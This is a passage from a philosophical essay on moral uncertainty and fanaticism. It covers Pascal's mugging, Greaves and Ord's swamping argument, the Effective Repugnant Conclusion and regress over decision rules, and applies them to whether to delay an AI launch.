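Homeowners buy buildings insurance even though, as Greaves and Ord point out, the chance of ever claiming on it is well under 1%. Makins gives the example of a driver who wears a seatbelt on a trip that will almost certainly end safely, and applies the same reasoning to morality. Someone who thinks that eating meat is probably fine, but might be a serious wrong, has good reason to accept a slightly less tasty meal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a starker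 case, in which a person is 49% confident that a species of animal matters morally and could do it massive harm to benefit a human very slightly. It seems reckless to harm the animals just because the view that they don't matter is a little more probable.

People use the same decision theory for uncertainty about the weather, elections and financial markets. Makins takes this as a reason to treat moral uncertainty the same way, unless someone can show a relevant difference.

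The insurance analogy supports giving weight to unlikely losses, but it doesn't show that this weight should grow without limit. A homeowner can lose only a house, and pays more for insurance than the average loss because ruin hurts more than a small yearly bill. On the total view, by contrast, each extra future life adds as much to the stakes as the one before.

An argument in the encyclopedia entry goes further. Suppose there are two policies that could benefit a million people. The first gives one of them, chosen at random, an extra year of life. The second has a one-in-a-million chance of giving all of them two extra years, and otherwise does nothing. Each person has a one-in-a-million chance of benefiting either way, but the benefit is twice as large under the second policy, so it seems better for everyone even though it will almost certainly help nobody. The same reasoning works for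 any number of people.

This is a strong argument for taking long shots when everyone affected counts, but it doesn't show that people should also defer to an improbable theory about who counts. In the ten-year example, waiting is worse on average for people alive today, and the two views disagree about whether it is better for anyone else.

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that refusing to act on small chances of enormous value also leads to severe problems. People who refuse must sometimes turn down attractive trade-offs, and how they rank their options can depend on remote events that their choices don't affect, including events in ancient Egypt.

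### The mugger and the cats

The standard case on the other side is Pascal's mugging, which Greaves and Ord adapt from Bostrom. An unarmed mugger asks for a wallet and promises to use secret powers to provide any finite amount of value in return. Suppose the victim thinks there is a 1 in 10^20 chance that this is true, and the wallet is worth 100 units. An offer of 10^23 units then has an expected value of 1,000 units, so someone who maximizes expected value should hand over the wallet. If the victim is more skeptical, the mugger can promise more.

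Greaves and Ord also give a moral version, in which someone is well over 99.9999% confident that setting cats on fire for fun is extremely bad but has a tiny credence in a theory on which it is good. If the stakes on that theory are large enough, maximizing expected moral value requires burning cats. They agree that this implication would be a reason to reject the method.

They don't think Pascal's mugging justifies abandoning expected value, which works well for ordinary risks, including unlikely ones. At most, the mugging justifies an exception for extremely small probabilities of extremely high stakes. They therefore ask whether a case of swamping is more like insuring against an unlikely risk or more like the mugging.

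Szabo and colleagues define terms for the cases in between. They call a rule *k*-fanatical if theories with a combined credence of at most *k* can always dominate it when their stakes are high enough, and *Pascalian* if this is true however small *k* is. They leave open where "low credence" begins. Someone could reasonably let a theory with 30% credence decide a matter and still refuse to burn cats when a far less probable theory calls for it.

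Greaves and Ord put their extinction case in the same category as insurance, for two reasons. First, an honest inquirer should probably have at least 1% credence in the total view and critical-level views, even if they strongly dislike the Repugnant Conclusion. The total view extends a plausible way of comparing populations of the same size, and a sizeable minority of specialists accept it. Second, the total view's recommendations in such cases are not repugnant. At most they override "rather mild contrary preferences", and most people already think that human extinction would be very bad.

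### Is a delay more like insurance?

Most of the probabilities in the ten-year example are closer than those in Greaves and Ord's case to the probabilities of events people insure against. The table shows the chance that a sacrifice proves worthwhile, which requires that the total view is true, the future is as large as assumed, and the sacrifice prevents an extinction.

| Case | Chance that the sacrifice pays off |
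|---|---|
| Greaves and Ord's case, 1% credence in the total view | One in 10 million |
| Ten-year wait, small future, 5% credence | One in 2,000 |
| Ten-year wait, large future, 1% credence | One in 10,000 |
| Ten-year wait, one-in-a-million chance of the large future, 1% credence | One in 10 billion |
| Ten-year wait, large future, one-in-a-billion credence | One in 100 billion |

In all four versions of the ten-year example, the calculation favors waiting. In the first two, waiting is like buying insurance against an unlikely disaster. In the last two, the case for waiting depends on odds that most people would ignore in daily life, though they are still far better than the mugger's.

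A credence of 1% doesn't by itself decide the matter, because it is below the break-even credence of 3.1% for the small future.

The second part of their test is harder to pass, because the preference for launching is strong on the person-affecting view. In their case, people alive today give up 0.1% of their lifetime well-being. In the ten-year example, they give up about a fifth of their life expectancy, or 6% at the actual death rate. An insurance premium is also usually a small, predictable payment by the person it protects. Here, the people who die during the wait bear most of the loss, and most of the benefit goes to people who do not exist yet.

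Ordinary intuitions may still favor waiting. If Häggström is right that most people would refuse to risk an AI catastrophe for a much longer life, the total view would override a calculation that few people find compelling. Many people also think causing deaths is worse than failing to prevent them, and those who die during a delay would die of disease and old age. This distinction makes the recommendation to wait easier to accept, but it is still not mild, because the delay would keep a treatment from people who need it.

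Delay may require a large sacrifice from people alive today, but that doesn't make the argument for it a Pascal's mugging. The mugger's offer is suspect because its probability of success is tiny, however much the mugger demands. The expected-value calculation already includes the losses to people alive today, and it favors delay only if the expected gain is larger. But the size of the sacrifice does weaken Greaves and Ord's reassurance that swamping requires little sacrifice in realistic cases. Someone who finds the result unacceptable even at 5% credence is objecting to the sacrifice itself, and changing only how we treat tiny probabilities would not answer that objection.

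### The Effective Weak Repugnant Conclusion

Greaves and Ord treat another result, the *Effective Repugnant Conclusion*, as much closer to the mugging. They call the ranking that results from maximizing expected moral value a person's *effective* ranking. Under the Effective Repugnant Conclusion, for any population of people with excellent lives, some larger population of lives barely worth living would be higher in that ranking.

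Maximizing expected moral value doesn't quite imply this, because credence in critical-level views raises the level of wellbeing above which an extra life counts as good. It does imply the *Effective Weak Repugnant Conclusion*, in which people in the larger population have lives barely above that raised level. For someone with little credence in critical-level views, the level is close to zero, so the two conclusions are almost the same.

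Suppose someone divides their credence between the total view and the average view, and compares a population of 10 billion people at a well-being of 100 with a second population at a well-being of 1. Assume that a one-point rise in average well-being matters as much on the average view as giving 10 billion people one extra point each does on the total view. Someone certain of the total view prefers the second population once it has more than a trillion people. At 1% credence in the total view, the threshold rises to about 99 trillion, and at one in a million it is about 10^18. Lower credence raises the threshold, but with any credence above zero, a large enough second population is still preferred.

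Greaves and Ord treat the effective Repugnant Conclusion differently from their extinction case because it follows from any credence above zero in the total view and most people find it strongly repugnant. They think it is more reasonable here to see the result as a refutation of the method. They also offer a partial defense. On most other views, the happy population is modestly better, while on the total view, a large enough population of barely good lives is vastly better. Someone could therefore reject the Repugnant Conclusion itself and still accept the effective version because of uncertainty.

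Greaves and Ord again propose a change that applies only to tiny probabilities and extreme stakes, which would leave the argument about extinction intact. But the repugnant ranking also follows at 1% credence, the minimum they think an honest inquirer should have. A change that preserves the extinction argument at 1% would preserve that ranking too. To treat the two cases differently at the same credence, Greaves and Ord have to rely on how repugnant the recommendations are, and people will disagree about that in the ten-year example.

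### Borrowing a solution from decision theory

MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the charge of fanaticism with Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that does someone mild harm. He is almost certain that utilitarianism is true but thinks there is a small chance that lying is absolutely forbidden. If breaking that ban would be infinitely wrong, any chance that it holds means he must not lie. They reply that the same problem arises with uncertainty about facts.

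The problem gets worse because Doug should also have some credence in a view on which failing to save the lives is infinitely wrong. Every option then has some chance of being infinitely wrong and some chance of being infinitely right, so its expected choiceworthiness is undefined. But factual uncertainty creates the same problem, for example for a person who gives some probability to an infinitely good heaven that only churchgoers can enter. MacAskill and colleagues accept that nobody has a wholly satisfactory solution. They expect the best solution for factual uncertainty to be the best one for moral uncertainty too, so the problem is not a special objection to their approach.

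Baker doubts that the solutions carry over. A cap on value fails if a person has some credence in an uncapped theory, and some decision theories that allow for risk aversion still let a theory with high enough stakes dominate. *Knowledge-first* decision theory is more promising. It lets people disregard possibilities they know to be false, even if their credence in them is above zero. For example, most people know that the mugger has no secret powers, so they can refuse to hand over their wallets.

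Nobody knows that the total view is false in the way we know that the mugger is lying. Baker makes this point about longtermism and absolute prohibitions, and extends it to amplified versions of theories. The mugger's story explains the facts much less well than the hypothesis that the mugger is lying. But an amplified theory is about as simple as the original and explains just as much, so the usual grounds for dismissing wild claims don't apply to it.

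Another solution is to ignore very small probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections, including that any threshold seems arbitrary and that many small risks can add up to a large one. The result also depends on how finely a person divides the possibilities, since splitting one outcome into many can push each below the threshold. Even if this solution worked, it would make little difference to much of the debate about AI. Someone who ignored chances below one in a billion would no longer wait in the last two cases in the table, but would still wait in the first two versions of the ten-year example. MacAskill and colleagues may be right that fanaticism needs no special solution under moral uncertainty, but a solution designed for Pascal's mugging could still leave the launch date to be decided by the total view.

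*Against being fanatical* (Birnbaum, 2025) suggests making exceptions to maximizing expected value. People choose moral principles partly for their simplicity and partly for their fit with judgments about cases, much as a statistician fits a curve to data. Because simplicity can be outweighed, a person could maximize expected value everywhere except in Pascal's muggings. A commenter objected that Birnbaum gave no example of a decision the proposal would change and no mathematical account of how to fit the curve. The objection matters for AI because the disputed cases fall between ordinary insurance and Pascal's mugging, so whether the exception covers them depends on where its boundary is drawn. Birnbaum doesn't expect the proposal to count against longtermism in general, and thinks the probabilities would probably have to be drastically lower for it to do so.

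### Doubt about the rule itself

A person can also be unsure which rule for combining theories is right. Suppose someone has 10% credence in the total view and 90% in the person-affecting view, and is deciding between maximizing expected choiceworthiness and My Favourite Theory. In the large future, maximizing expected choiceworthiness favors waiting by about 10^22 life-years. My Favourite Theory favors launching, because it follows the person-affecting view, on which 2.2 × 10^12 life-years are at stake. If this person weighs the two rules by credence and stakes, a credence of one in four billion in maximizing expected choiceworthiness is enough to favor waiting.

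Baker raises this problem for a proposal to convert choiceworthiness into a capped utility before averaging. In the example, a person is 99.999% confident in a moderate theory and 0.001% confident in a fanatical one.

| | Moderate theory's option | Fanatical theory's option |
|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | 10 | 15 |
| Expected capped utility | 9.97 | 5 |

As the fanatical theory's stakes grow, the 15 rises without limit while the figures in the second row barely change. Anyone who follows the capped rule must do so even though far more seems to be at stake if the uncapped rule is right. Baker adds that nothing practical follows until there is a way to choose between rules. The stake-sensitive rule prevails only if stakes also count in that choice. If the person instead follows whichever rule they find most probable, My Favourite Theory can govern both the choice between rules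 and the choice between moral theories.

In the small future, the same person needs about 31% credence in expected choiceworthiness before waiting comes out ahead. If they are unsure at every level about which rule to follow, each further level reduces the total view's influence. With 10% credence in the stake-sensitive rule at each level, waiting in the large future still comes out ahead after nine levels of doubt, but not after ten.

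Few people could form ten such doubts. MacAskill and colleagues answer the worry about an infinite regress by saying that even working out what fourth-level uncertainty means is tricky. They suggest that people go up the levels until they reach a question they are not uncertain about, perhaps because they have never considered it, and follow the answer there. This gives an answer, but it can make a launch date depend on where someone stopped thinking.

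Philosophers disagree about how serious the regress is. According to the encyclopedia entry, Brian Weatherson considers it fatal to the search for rational rules about moral uncertainty, while Sepielli thinks it may still be better to account for more of one's doubts, even if nobody can account for all of them. Philip Trammell has shown that, under fairly strong assumptions, the competing rules eventually agree on how to rank the options as a person moves up the levels of the regress.

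Baker mentions another response, *hard externalism* about decision theory, which would stop the regress at the second level. On this view, people who are unsure which decision theory is right should follow the true one, and no further rule takes account of their doubt. But anyone who uses this view to defend a rule for moral uncertainty has to explain why doubts about morality should affect what people do when doubts about decision theory should not.

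Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, argues that even people who doubt fanaticism should mostly act as fanatics. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that value has a limit and that it has none, and can choose one of three prizes:

- **A**: 50,000 units of value if value has a limit.
- **B**: 10 billion units if it has none.
- **C**: a one-in-10^100 chance of infinite value if it has none.

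B seems better than A, since it offers far more at the same odds. B and C deliver their prizes only if value has no limit, and the essay at first assumes that, if so, any chance of infinite value is better than a finite amount. That makes C better than B and, by transitivity, better than A. The essay uses a similar series of prizes to argue that fanaticism also prevails over views that ignore tiny probabilities. Bentham's Bulldog concludes that anyone who rejects this reasoning must either deny that B is better than A or give up transitivity.

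Michael O'Connor objected that the argument treats value as something people can count, like apples, and assumes that all the theories use the same units. Bentham's Bulldog answered that the argument requires only that some benefits on one view be clearly better than some benefits on another. That assumption is weaker, but someone who denies all comparisons between theories would reject it too. The step from B to C can also be challenged, because a person who ignores tiny probabilities when making a final decision would ignore C, even with some credence in fanaticism. The argument works only if that person defers to the fanatical view whenever the prizes depend on it, which is much of what the argument was supposed to establish.

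If the argument works, it also undermines the total view's case for delay. The large future contains a finite amount of value, so any difference in the chance of infinite value would outweigh it. Baker warns that people who accept fanaticism would have to make research into high-stakes theories a top priority, and would end up studying comparative religion and mysticism in search of ever larger infinities. For them, the best launch date would be the one with the highest chance of infinite value, even if it were worse for people alive today and for the 10^23 who might come later.
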